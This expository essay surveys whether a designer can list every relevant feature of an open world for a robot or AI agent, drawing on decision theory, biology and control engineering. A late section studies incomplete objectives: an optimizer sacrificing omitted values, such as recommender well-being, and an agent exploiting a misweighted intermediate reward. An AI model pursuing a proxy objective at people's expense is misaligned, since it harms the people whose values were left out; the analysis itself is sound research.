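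One of their models has four states, and only state 1 represents a real situation. In state 1, the agent considers all four states possible, while in each of the others it knows which state it is in. The model also specifies which states the agent fails to distinguish in its thinking.

| State the agent is in | States it fails to distinguish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 |
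| 4 | 2 and 3 |

The agent is unaware of any event that separates states it fails to distinguish. For example, it is unaware of the event that the true state is 2 when it is in states 1, 3 and 4, but aware of it in state 2. In state 1 it considers state 2 possible, so it does not know that it is unaware of the event. All of Dekel and colleagues' conditions hold in state 1, and the agent is unaware of something even though it knows the whole state space. In states 3 and 4 it does know that it is unaware of the event, which is absurd, but the model is not meant to describe those states.

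The defence depends on a disputed view of what events are. Fritz and Lederman prove that ordinary models exclude partial unawareness if we also assume that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. They reject the assumption about "p and q" when awareness means attending to something or having the concepts for it. In an ordinary model, all contradictions are the same event, because none is true in any state. "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" is therefore the same event as "there is a black hole and there is no black hole". Someone without the concept of a black hole can conceive of this event but not of the event that there is a black hole. This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks that the two contradictions are about different things. Dekel and colleagues argued that two assumptions jointly cause the problem, one of which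 is that claims true in the same states are identical.

Whichever side is right, the modeller has to list the possibilities that the agent is unaware of. In the example of the firm's sale, the analyst has thought of both the lawsuit and the innovation. Schipper remarks that showing one kind of model to the buyer would make the buyer aware of the lawsuit. A designer can therefore use such models to represent what a robot or its user overlooks, but not to find out what the designer has overlooked.

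### When a new possibility turns up

Suppose the designer now learns about the glass door and wants to add it to the model. Bayes' rule cannot do this, because it only redistributes probability among states already in the model. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes a rule for updating probabilities when the set of states grows.

In Karni and Vierø's framework, a state specifies the consequence of every available act. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. If someone discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9. Karni and Vierø give the example of syphilis, a new consequence of sexual intercourse for Europeans after the voyages to the Americas. If someone instead discovers a third act, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two according to what the new act would lead to. Their example is the first artificial nuclear chain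 reaction, a new way to produce electricity and explosions. Giving a robot a new ability can therefore enlarge the list of states even if the room stays the same.

The rule is that a discovery leaves the ratios among the old probabilities unchanged. If π(s) is the probability of an old state *s* before the discovery and π′(s) is its probability afterwards, then for any two old states that the agent considered possible:

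π′(s) / π′(t) = π(s) / π(t)

For example, a robot has stopped halfway across a room, and its designer assigns a probability of 0.6 to the robot being stuck against the sofa and 0.4 to its battery being flat. The designer then learns that the room has a glass door and assigns 0.10 to the robot being stuck against the door. This leaves 0.90 for the old explanations. Dividing it in the old ratio of 3 to 2 gives 0.54 for the sofa and 0.36 for the battery.

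Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The main one is that a discovery should not change someone's preference between two options that differ only in the old states. Suppose the designer is indifferent between winning £2 if the sofa is to blame and winning £3 if the battery is. Both bets are worth £1.20 on average. Neither pays anything if the glass door is to blame, so learning about the door seems to give the designer no reason to prefer either. With the new probabilities, both are worth £1.08.

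The rule does not determine how much probability the new explanation should get. If the designer gives the door 0.01, the old explanations get 0.594 and 0.396. If the designer gives it 0.50, they get 0.30 and 0.20. Both assignments satisfy the rule, but they would lead the designer to look in different places first.

The rule also assumes that the discovery is not evidence about the old possibilities, which is often false. Suppose cups keep breaking in a kitchen where a robot works. Its designer assigns a probability of 0.6 to the robot gripping them too tightly and 0.4 to it putting them down too near the edge of the table. The designer then learns that the kitchen is on a ship, a possibility they had never considered. Because ships roll, the second explanation becomes more likely relative to the first, so the ratio of 3 to 2 should change even though the discovery adds no third explanation.

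Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) offers a more general rule that allows for this. The agent first divides its old probabilities among the newly distinguished cases and then applies Bayes' rule. The designer might give the kitchen a 10 per cent chance of being on a ship if the grip was to blame, and a 30 per cent chance if the edge was. The two cases involving a ship then have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.12. Once the designer knows that there is a ship, these become one third and two thirds, so the edge, which was the less likely explanation, is now the more likely one.

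Piermont's example is a patient who may have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor reports that C turns out to have two variants and that tests rule out one of them. If the patient had thought the variants equally likely, the new probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, but it is now four times as likely as C, up from twice.

One could defend Karni and Vierø's rule by applying it only to the discovery and using Bayes' rule for any evidence that comes with it. This works for the patient, who could hear about the variants first and the tests later. It is less convincing for the ship, because finding out that there is a ship is both the discovery and the evidence. Piermont shows that when unforeseen evidence cuts across all the old possibilities like this, the old probabilities can change in almost any way, except that zeros stay at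 zero. Karni and Vierø's simpler rule is therefore a reasonable default when the discovery is a new rival explanation that has no bearing on the others, but the designer has to judge whether it has any.

### The "something else" category

A designer might hope to prepare for discoveries by adding "something else" to the list of things that could stop the robot, after the sofa, the footstool and the lamp. The list is then logically exhaustive, since whatever stops the robot is either one of the named objects or not.

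The designer can estimate the probability of hitting the sofa from the sofa's size and position, but the entry "something else" has no size or position. It also has no definite consequence, because it could be a glass door, a sleeping cat or a flight of stairs. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, treats an incomplete set of states and states without a unique consequence as separate departures from Savage's small worlds. A catch-all entry completes the set but adds a state without a unique consequence.

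It is also hard to apply evidence to "something else". If the robot's microphone records a thud, the designer can work out how much this favours the sofa over the lamp by asking how often each would cause a thud. The designer can't do this for "something else", because how often it would cause a thud depends on what it is. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012) describes a related difficulty that the economist George Shackle raised in the 1950s. If someone spreads probability over five hypotheses and then thinks of a sixth, the other five must all lose some. For this reason, Shackle doubted that probability theory was adequate for decisions made with an incomplete list of hypotheses.

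Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, nevertheless give "none of the above" both a probability and a value. They acknowledge that the agents in their earlier model are short-sighted, because those agents assume their current list is complete however often it has proved incomplete. In the new model, the value of the unknown expresses the agent's attitude towards it, such as fear or excitement, and an observer can infer that value from the agent's choices. The agent can bet on receiving an unknown consequence only in states where one turns up, because nobody could deliver it otherwise.

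They illustrate this with a patient choosing between two medicines. The old one has been used for years, and its effects are known. The new one seems more effective but may have side effects that nobody can yet describe. To put numbers on the example, let success be worth 1 and failure 0. The old medicine succeeds with probability 0.6. The new one succeeds with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.2 and has some other outcome with probability 0.1. If the patient values that other outcome at *u*, the new medicine has an expected value of 0.7 + 0.1*u*, which is higher than the old one's 0.6 only if *u* is above −1.

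A patient who chooses the old medicine must therefore value the unknown at −1 or less. This value describes the patient's attitude but doesn't show whether the fear is justified. Two engineers with the same evidence but different temperaments could reach opposite decisions about a robot, and both would be rational under the model.

The calculation is more useful in reverse. The patient may be able to judge whether an unknown side effect would be worse, on average, than −1, which is as far below failure as failure is below success, even without knowing exactly how bad it would be. If the chance of something else is only 0.01 and the chance of failure is 0.29, the threshold falls to −10. The patient still has to estimate the probability, perhaps from the record of other new medicines. Statistical rules exist for estimating how often new kinds of thing turn up, and *Predicting the Unpredictable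 under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) derives some of them from assumptions about choice.

It is therefore rational for a designer to reserve some probability for "something else", to check how bad the unknown would have to be to change a decision, and to prefer the option with the longer record when two options are otherwise close. The designer can do all this without knowing what "something else" contains, but would need to know that to decide which sensor to fit or what to test.

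### What a designer can know about the list

Dekel and colleagues' conditions prevent an agent from knowing that it is unaware of a particular event, but they allow it to know that it is unaware of something. In every state of Fritz and Lederman's four-state model, the agent is unaware of some event. In state 1 it therefore knows that it is unaware of something, although there is no particular event that it knows it is unaware of.

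Experience gives designers reason to believe that there are possibilities they have not thought of. Schipper endorses an argument by Simon Grant and John Quiggin that people who have become aware of new possibilities in the past should infer that there may be others. The designers of radar stations, robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars all learned of important features only after their systems were in use. Anyone who lists the features of a similarly open environment has good reason to think that the list is incomplete. The inference is much weaker for a closed environment such as a simulated world of blocks.

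Discoveries do not always bring the list closer to completion. Karni and Vierø point out that each newly explored region of the Earth left fewer to explore, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody could have asked before. A designer who adds the glass door to the list might conclude that one fewer thing is missing, or might wonder whether the list omits other transparent objects in the room.

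## Arguments that no complete list can exist

A designer who keeps finding omissions like the glass door has good reason to think the list of features is still incomplete. Some computer scientists, biologists and philosophers go further and argue that no such list could ever be complete. Their arguments start from the size of the world, the new uses that people and animals find for things, the way an agent's goals determine what matters, or the way people change their behaviour once an agent is in use. How much each argument proves depends on what "listing everything" means.

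### Three meanings of "listing everything"

Making a complete list can mean writing a finite list before deployment, which is the sense used so far. The list may be very long, but somebody has to finish writing it.

A complete list can also mean a listing procedure, a method that would eventually produce any given item even if it never finishes. For example, counting upwards from one never ends, but it eventually reaches any whole number you name.

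A complete list can also mean a basic vocabulary that can describe every difference between two states of the world. The kitchen with 20 two-valued features has 1,048,576 states. Any set of these states defines a further feature, whether the kitchen is in one of them, so there are 2^1,048,576 features in all. That number has 315,653 digits, so nobody could list them all. But a model that records the 20 basic features loses no information about the rest, just as a model that records whether Fodor's refrigerator is on loses no information about fridgeons.

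A procedure for listing what matters is easy to write if it may also list things that don't. A computer could print every string of letters and spaces in order of length, and it would eventually print a description of any feature describable in English. At a billion strings a second, printing every string up to the length of "there is a glass door" would take about 38 trillion years. Most of the output would be gibberish, and nothing would mark the sentences that described consequential features. The procedure is useless to a designer, but anyone who claims that no algorithm can list what matters has to explain why this one does not count.

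### An agent smaller than its world

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who study agents that learn from rewards, proposed the big world hypothesis in 2024. The hypothesis, as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". It cannot fully perceive the state of the world, and it cannot represent the value of every state or the best action in it. In an earlier talk, summarised by the Canadian research institute Amii (2023), Javed said that even unlimited data would not remove this limit. He concluded that such agents should never stop learning and should use algorithms that need little computation.

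This is a hypothesis about many problems. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts it with a rival, the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, according to which larger models converge on the same optimal representation, if there is one. If this rival hypothesis is right, an agent trained on a wide enough range of simulated worlds should cope with the real world without further training.

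Another version of the argument applies to agents of any size. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent called Emmy who is part of the environment she acts in. She must be smaller than the environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) adds that a model of everything would have to include Emmy, and that a fully detailed model of Emmy would be as big as she is.

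The conclusion also requires that the world have more irregular detail than Emmy can store. Her size would not otherwise limit her, because a part can contain an accurate description of the whole if the whole is regular enough. For example, a floor tile has room for the instruction "repeat this tile in every direction". Any real kitchen surely has too much irregular detail for Emmy to store, including the scratches on the pans.

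Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise this argument mathematically in *The World Is Bigger!*. They consider environments that can run any computer program and in which each small region changes according to its immediate surroundings. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a pattern of finitely many cells, some of which serve as its inputs, outputs and memory.

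One argument is that an agent's capacity is always finite, so there is some behaviour it cannot produce. Suppose its memory consists of ten binary cells, which can be in 2^10 = 1,024 states. The agent then receives one of the 2,048 possible sequences of 11 black or white signals. At least two of these sequences must leave its memory in the same state, so it can't repeat every sequence correctly afterwards. An agent with a larger memory has the same problem with longer sequences.

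Lewandowski and colleagues also define interactivity, a quantity that is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but becomes predictable to someone who knows its past behaviour. They prove that an agent trying to maximise a practical version of this quantity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. In an experiment, they trained neural networks to pursue this goal with nothing to observe except their own previous actions. Networks with only linear layers sustained their interactivity, and deeper ones reached higher levels, while the interactivity of a standard nonlinear network collapsed. These results apply to agents with this particular goal. A robot that only has to make tea doesn't need ever more complex behaviour, so the theorem does not show that a fixed list would hold it back.

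Adding memory helps only if the world does not become more complex at the same rate. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) proves that if a learner's memory grows faster than the complexity of its environment, its losses from imperfect learning shrink towards zero. If complexity grows at least as fast as memory, the losses are not guaranteed to shrink towards zero. Under a further assumption, the learner eventually does worse than it did at any given earlier point, despite having more memory.

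All these results concern how much an agent can store about the states of the world, but a list of features is much shorter than a list of states. If a world has 300 two-valued features, a designer can name them all on a few sheets of paper, but they combine into 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90. The observable universe has only about 10^80 particles. The list of features would therefore be complete even though no agent could store the best action for each state.

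An infinite world can also have a finite list of what matters. In the Game of Life, the colour of a cell one step from now depends on 9 cells, and its colour two steps from now depends on 25. Its colour 100 steps from now depends on at most 201 × 201 = 40,401 cells, so an agent that cares only about that colour could ignore the rest of the grid. Physics sets a similar limit for a household robot, since nothing more than a light-hour away can affect its next hour of work. But that region includes Jupiter, so the list could still be long.

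How much detail an agent needs depends on what it has to do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, anyone who knows how an agent would pursue a wide range of goals can use this alone to reconstruct an approximate model of its environment. This model must become more detailed as the agent makes fewer mistakes or pursues longer-term goals, but a sparser one that covers the more common events is otherwise enough. The argument from size is therefore a bigger problem for a general assistant than for a tea-making robot, which might fit everything it needs into a small memory.

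The argument from size rules out a finite list only if the features that matter are themselves too numerous to write down, which nobody has shown. It doesn't rule out a procedure for listing them, because a short program can print a list too long for it to store. It also doesn't rule out a basic vocabulary for describing them. For example, two colours and a system of coordinates are enough to describe any state of the Game of Life, including the agents in it.

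### New uses for old things

People make screwdrivers to turn screws, but they also use them to open paint tins, wedge doors and punch holes. Which features matter depends on the use. The shape of the tip matters for turning a screw, while the thickness of the handle may matter more for wedging a door. A complete list of the features that matter is therefore impossible if nobody can list all the uses.

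Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that biologists cannot state the space of possibilities for evolution in advance, because evolution keeps producing new functions, and with them new quantities to measure. A physicist studying a gas, by contrast, can choose a few quantities, such as pressure, volume and temperature, and state the space of possibilities before making any prediction.

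Their main example is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that keeps a fish from sinking or rising. It evolved from the lungs of early fish. Water got into some of these lungs, and the resulting sac of air and water happened to be useful for controlling buoyancy. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. The organ made this new way of life possible, although natural selection had favoured it only for its effect on buoyancy.

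Longo and colleagues argue that nobody could name every existing human trait that might acquire a new function in the next three million years, because nobody can name all the environments in which humans might live, or the traits that would prove useful there. They add, "Nor could we know we had completed the list." They describe the possible uses of a part of an organism as "indefinite and unorderable", and conclude that no algorithm can list them.

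A collection can be indefinite and unorderable and still have a complete list. It is indefinite if it has blurred edges, as when it is unclear whether wedging a door and propping up a window count as one use or two. Such a collection may still be finite, and a designer can include all the doubtful cases. By "unorderable", Longo and colleagues mean that evolution branches, so that organs on different branches cannot be compared. But a list does not need a natural order, just as a library can shelve its novels alphabetically even if nobody can rank them.

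The computer that prints every string would eventually print every use that someone can describe. Longo and colleagues could reply that printing a sentence is different from knowing that it describes a use. If the computer had started in 1700, it might have printed "a screwdriver can show whether a socket is live", but nobody at the time could have understood it. Their argument is therefore stronger against the claim that people can recognise every use in advance than against the claim that an algorithm could produce them all.

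A physicist might object that the space of possibilities already contains every swim bladder, since each one is an arrangement of particles. Longo and colleagues reply that a description of particles includes all of an organ's effects, such as a heart's pumping and its noise, but doesn't identify which one is the organ's function. They also point out that physicists chose their spaces of possibilities after studying how things move. In some physical systems the number of particles varies, but any new particle is of a known kind. Similarly, a designer who doesn't know how many cups a kitchen contains has a much easier problem than one who doesn't know what kinds of things it contains.

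This reply shows that a physical vocabulary would not tell a designer which features matter, but not that the vocabulary leaves anything out. If every particle is in the same position in two kitchens, each screwdriver could do the same things in both.

Longo and colleagues give an example of possibilities that are easy to describe but too numerous to try out. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so there are 20^200, or about 10^260, possible proteins with 200 amino acids. The universe could not make all of them in 10^39 times its present age, even if every particle in it only made proteins, at the fastest rate physics allows. An alphabet of 20 letters is enough to name each protein, and a simple program could list them all alphabetically given enough time. But the list would not include what an organism might use each protein for.

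### Programs that propose new uses

Programs can already propose many uses for objects. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-5.2 to divide 3,816 household objects into 26,238 parts, describe the physical properties of each part, and record 157,427 possible uses, or about 41 per object. The records include conditions, such as having to break a piece of glass before cutting with it. They also distinguish between states of the same object, such as an empty vacuum-cleaner bag, which can store things, and a full one, which can serve as a cushion.

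The researchers turned some of these uses into about 14,000 problems. For each problem, GPT-5.2 took a recorded use and wrote a situation that called for it, without mentioning the use. The language model under test received the situation and a description of every object present, and had to choose an object and the part to use, then explain how to use it. Qian and colleagues tested ten models. The table gives some of the scores, as percentages of problems.

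| Model | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1 | 18.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2 | 11.9 |
| Average of all ten | 51.5 | 19.1 |

The models chose the right object about half the time but usually chose the wrong part of it. They did better when the intended use was more common or more natural. Larger models in the same family scored higher, but the gains shrank with size. Qwen3 scored 18.8 per cent with 4 billion parameters, 24.8 per cent with 14 billion and 25.9 per cent with 32 billion.

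These scores may make the models look worse at finding uses than they are. Each problem has one official answer, and a language model judged whether any other object or part would have worked better. If the judge overlooked a good alternative, a model that chose it would lose the point. GPT-5.2 solved only 18.2 per cent of problems built from uses it had recorded itself, which is suspicious. Thinking of uses for a given part may be easier than finding the right part for a given problem, or many of the official answers may not be clearly the best. Newer models may also do better.

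The collection of uses is more relevant to the argument than the scores. It shows that an algorithm can list unusual uses that nobody gave it, which counts against the idea that programs can only repeat uses their designers had in mind. But even if every entry were correct, the collection would not show that a screwdriver has no further uses. Longo and colleagues' remark about not knowing when the list is complete applies to the 157,427 uses as much as to a list written by a designer.

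### What matters to a living thing

Water is a different problem for a paramecium, a single-celled organism, than for a porpoise. To the paramecium it is a thick syrup that it has to drill through, while the porpoise hardly notices the thickness and needs a streamlined body. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, use this example to show that relevance belongs neither to the world alone nor to the organism alone. It arises between them. They call the process of finding what matters relevance realization, and argue that no algorithm can fully capture it. Their argument has five main steps:

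1. An algorithm works within a small world, because someone has to define its symbols and operations before it can run.
2. Organisms live in a large world, so they must turn a vague situation into a well-defined problem before they can apply any rule or heuristic to it.
3. The features that might be relevant have no property in common across all situations, and nobody can state them in advance as a mathematical set.
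4. If an algorithm tries to choose the limits of a problem by solving another problem, that problem needs limits too, and so on without end.
5. Relevance realization therefore cannot be completely formalised. Since organisms do manage it, they must be doing something that is not an algorithm.

Jaeger and colleagues trace this ability to the way living things maintain themselves. A cell constantly rebuilds the parts that keep it alive, which gives it its own goal of staying alive. Its goals determine which opportunities in its surroundings matter to it, and acting on those opportunities creates new ones and sometimes new goals. A machine has only the goals somebody gives it, so on their account it never encounters the problem of relevance. They accept that a program can simulate parts of this process but say the simulation will always leave something out.

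The conclusion goes beyond what the steps support in two places. The regress in step 4, like Dreyfus's regress of contexts, ends if the reasoner has a starting point that it did not have to choose. Jaeger and colleagues themselves describe how bacteria swim towards sugar because of an automatic response that evolved through trial and error. A program can also start with responses that it did not calculate but got from a designer or from training. The regress therefore gives no reason to think that organisms can do something algorithms cannot.

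If there is no complete theory of relevance, it also doesn't follow that there is no algorithm for relevance. This inference has the same problem as Fodor's conclusion about minds, since living things manage with imperfect methods too. A bacterium, for example, may follow a trail of sugar into danger.

Jaeger and colleagues compare their argument to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so no procedure can list all the true statements of arithmetic without also listing false ones. But Jaeger and colleagues do not prove that the relevant features of a kitchen are also impossible to list exactly. They only ask whether it would be surprising if the world were harder to formalise than mathematics.

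According to Jaeger and colleagues, computationalists regard picking out the relevant features as part of solving the problem, so one algorithm can do both. In predictive processing, for example, an agent predicts its sensory input, measures its errors, and gives more weight to sources of information whose errors are falling quickly. Jaeger and colleagues object that this does not explain where the sources or the agent's goals came from. A computationalist can reply that a robot gets its camera from its designer much as an animal gets its eyes from evolution. Wong and colleagues' system also turned loosely worded stories about sports into well-defined programs, which seems to be the step that Jaeger and colleagues say only living things can take.

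Where a goal comes from makes little difference to a designer's list of relevant features, though it may matter for whether a machine is an agent in the full sense. Jaeger and colleagues say that a feature's relevance depends on the agent's goals and on whether the situation helps or hinders them. A crack in the cup is relevant to making tea whether the goal came from the robot or from its owner.

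Jaeger and colleagues' argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone could write a finite list for an agent whose goals keep changing. A robot that tidies away a box may uncover a door, and its owner may then ask it to clean the room behind it. The argument is weaker for a robot with one fixed task. It also does not rule out a listing procedure, because in step 3 they assert without proof that the relevant features cannot be stated as a set. They also say that there may be no end to the ways of dividing the world into features. But the kitchen with 20 features has more divisions than anyone could list, and its basic vocabulary still describes them all.

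### Other people's reactions

Once a designer deploys an agent, other people may change what they do in response, and a list of features made beforehand is then out of date. Jaeger and colleagues give the example that if somebody found a way to predict the stock market, traders would act on the predictions, and the market would stop behaving as it had before.

Suppose a designer builds a route planner for 1,000 drivers who cross a town. The main road always takes 30 minutes. The side road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 20 cars on it. Before the planner goes into use, 100 drivers take the side road, so it takes 15 minutes, and the designer records it as the faster route. If the planner then sends everyone that way, the journey takes 60 minutes.

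An economist would reply that the designer should have included the reaction in the model. Traffic is in equilibrium when no driver can save time by switching routes alone, which happens here when 400 drivers take the side road and both routes take 30 minutes. The designer can calculate this before deployment, and the forecast will still be right after drivers hear it. The reaction only changed the number of cars on the side road, a feature the designer could have listed from the start.

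Some people try to make predictions fail. If a driver reads every forecast of her route and then takes the other road, no forecast she reads can be right. But a model that includes both roads as possibilities still covers whichever one she takes. Her behaviour makes her choice unpredictable without adding anything to the list of features.

The argument is stronger when people respond in ways the model leaves out. Residents of the side road might block it with flower tubs, or teenagers might walk up and down it with a cartload of phones so that the planner mistakes them for a traffic jam. The equilibrium calculation included only the choice between two roads, so it could not have produced either response. A designer who thinks of the flower tubs can add them to the model, but the calculation does not help anyone think of them.

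Reactions therefore add to the argument from new uses, because people can also find new uses for the agent itself. They also make omissions harder to avoid, since someone who knows what is on the list can look for something outside it. None of this rules out a listing procedure or a basic vocabulary, because an object put to a new use, such as a flower tub placed in the road, could already be described before anyone used it that way.

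### Logical, physical and practical impossibility

A task is logically impossible if doing it would involve a contradiction, and physically impossible if the universe lacks the time or material for it. It is practically impossible if logic and physics allow it but nobody has the knowledge and means to do it.

A complete list is logically possible in at least some cases. Suppose a robot receives one yes-or-no signal before each of ten yes-or-no choices. A policy specifies a choice for every sequence of signals the robot might have received so far. There are 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 such sequences, so there are 2^2,046 policies, or about 10^616. Suppose also that each policy would turn out either well or badly from any given state. The designer could then include one feature for each policy, recording whether that policy would turn out well from the current state. Two states that agree on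 all these features have the same value under every policy, so a model that includes them leaves out nothing that affects a policy's value.

This list is finite, but it is physically impossible to write because it has far more entries than there are particles in the observable universe. It would also be worthless as a guide, since filling it in would require knowing how everything would turn out. A much shorter list of ordinary features might do the same job, and none of the four arguments rules this out.

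No general method can certify that every feature left off a list is harmless. Suppose a kitchen contains a computer that will unlock the back door if its program ever finishes. The wire from the computer to the lock matters only if the program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine whether a program finishes for every program. The designer could run the program and would eventually find out if it finished, but no amount of waiting would prove that it never will. This limit disappears if the robot works for only an hour, because the designer then just has to know what the program does in that hour.

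It is physically impossible to store every state of a large world or try out every protein, but a complete list of features does not require either. For an open environment, such a list is impossible only in practice, because the designer would have to foresee uses nobody has found, goals nobody has set and reactions nobody has tried, and would have no general way to tell when the list was finished.

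## Whether safe action needs a complete list

Engineers build lifts and bridges without foreseeing everything that could happen to them, so a designer may not need a complete list. The risk depends on how much harm an omission can do. The harm can be serious if an agent's objective leaves out something people value, because the agent may sacrifice it to get more of what the objective includes.

### What an incomplete objective can cost

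Suppose a robot gardener has 10 litres of water a day for tomatoes and roses. If the tomatoes get x litres and the roses get y, the garden is worth √x + √y to its owner. An equal split is best and gives 2√5 ≈ 4.47. If the designer's objective counts only the tomatoes, the robot gives them all the water, and the value falls to √10 ≈ 3.16.

The loss can be much larger if the owner values the plants differently. Suppose the garden's value is ln x + ln y, which is 3.22 for an equal split. The value drops to 2.20 if the roses get 1 litre, to −2.30 if they get a hundredth of a litre, and to −6.91 if they get a ten-thousandth. It falls without limit as the roses' share approaches zero.

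Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot raises its score on the objective as far as it can. The paper proves that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is then at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce one of them and use the freed resources to improve its score.

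A minimum may be tolerable, so the paper's main theorem identifies when the result is a disaster. It requires that the states that are both possible and at least as good as a given level form a compact set, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The robot then eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens whichever attributes the objective mentions and however the robot improves its score. Without compactness, there is some incomplete objective that a robot could pursue to the limit while the person's utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

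In the square-root garden, the roses cannot get less than zero water, which limits the loss. The logarithmic garden has no such lower limit if we measure each plant's share by its logarithm, and it meets both conditions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system's objective counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and the system raises the first two together at the expense of the other two.

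| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score under the objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the score and the total value rise together, so a designer who tested the system briefly would conclude that it worked. In the last step, the system raises its score by 0.14 points and lowers total value by 1.86. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that total value rose and then fell in a similar way for every pair of attributes they could put in the objective.

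### When the loss stays small

Several of the theorem's assumptions often fail in practice. Many omitted attributes, such as the cleanliness of a rug, can only get so bad, and people can tolerate the worst case. Many also don't have to be sacrificed to do the task better. A robot can usually make better tea without making the curtains any worse, whereas in the theorem it can always gain by giving up some of any attribute it does not count.

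The theorem also assumes that the robot never stops optimizing. A satisficing robot, which stops after one decent cup of tea, may never reach the point where its score and its owner's interests diverge. People can also change the objective or switch the robot off if they dislike the results. These points are more reassuring for a tea-making robot than for a general assistant, which has more ways of trading one thing for another and may pursue a goal for much longer.

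The theorem is about objectives rather than models. Its attributes are things people value, such as healthy roses. A consequential feature, such as a gull in the road or glue under a beer glass, matters only through its effects. The theorem therefore does not show that every model gap is dangerous.

A complete list of what people value would not guarantee a good result either, because the designer could still give an item the wrong weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent whose objective gives a small reward to an intermediate state that is useful only as a means to a goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, but the agent then has to wait about 1,000 steps before it can earn them again, so pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 points a step. If the designer leaves nothing out but mistakenly gives the intermediate state 5 points a step, the agent earns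 the most by staying there forever.

### Bounding an error without naming it

Control engineers have long designed machines using models they know are incomplete. Suppose a robot arm carries a tray of tea. The designer's model treats the arm as rigid, but the real arm bends slightly and the tea sloshes. Engineers call such omitted behaviour unmodeled dynamics. In robust control, the designer assumes a limit on the error this behaviour can cause, without describing the behaviour itself, and chooses a controller that works for any error within that limit.

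The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in the 1960s, gives one condition for this. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of a signal passing through it. The theorem requires each part of the system to be stable on its own. Suppose the modelled part, the rigid arm with its controller, has a gain of 4, and the unmodelled part has a gain of δ. A wobble of size 1 comes out of the modelled part with a size of at most 4. The unmodelled part turns this into a wobble of at most 4δ, which goes round the loop again.

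The wobble is certain to die away if 4δ is less than 1, which means the model error δ must be below 0.25. If δ is 0.2, the wobble's size on successive rounds is at most 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. If δ is 0.3, the limits are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, so the theorem doesn't rule out a wobble that grows until the tea spills. Gentler corrections allow larger errors. A gain of 2 raises the limit on δ to 0.5, though the arm will probably respond more slowly.

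A single limit on the model's error can replace a list of causes, because it covers the error whether the bending or the sloshing produces it. Engineers can set this limit by shaking the real arm at many speeds, comparing its movements with the model's predictions, and adding a safety margin. A limit measured with four cups on the tray may not apply to a bucket of water, so the designer needs some idea of what people will put on the tray to know which loads to test.

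The limit also covers only the quantities that the designer chose to measure. If these are the arm's position and speed, the arm can meet every requirement while tea drips onto a rug. Robust control therefore works best against unknown causes of a known kind of error. The invisible pendulum that Boult and colleagues imagined above their cart and pole might not disrupt a controller designed for knocks as strong as the pendulum's, even if its designer had never thought of pendulums. A limit on wobbles would not cover a glass door that stops the arm altogether, because that is a large deviation from the model.

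### Payoffs without descriptions

Economists have studied a similar problem with contracts. Two firms may want to agree on a sale before anyone can describe the product. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that the firms may not need a description, because they ultimately care about payoffs. If the firms can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs, they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

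In a simple case that they describe, only one kind of good will be useful to the buyer. It will be worth £100, but nobody can yet say what it is. The contract states that the seller will later name a good, which the buyer can accept for £100 or reject and pay nothing. The seller then has every reason to name the useful one. The two parties can divide the gain through an upfront payment.

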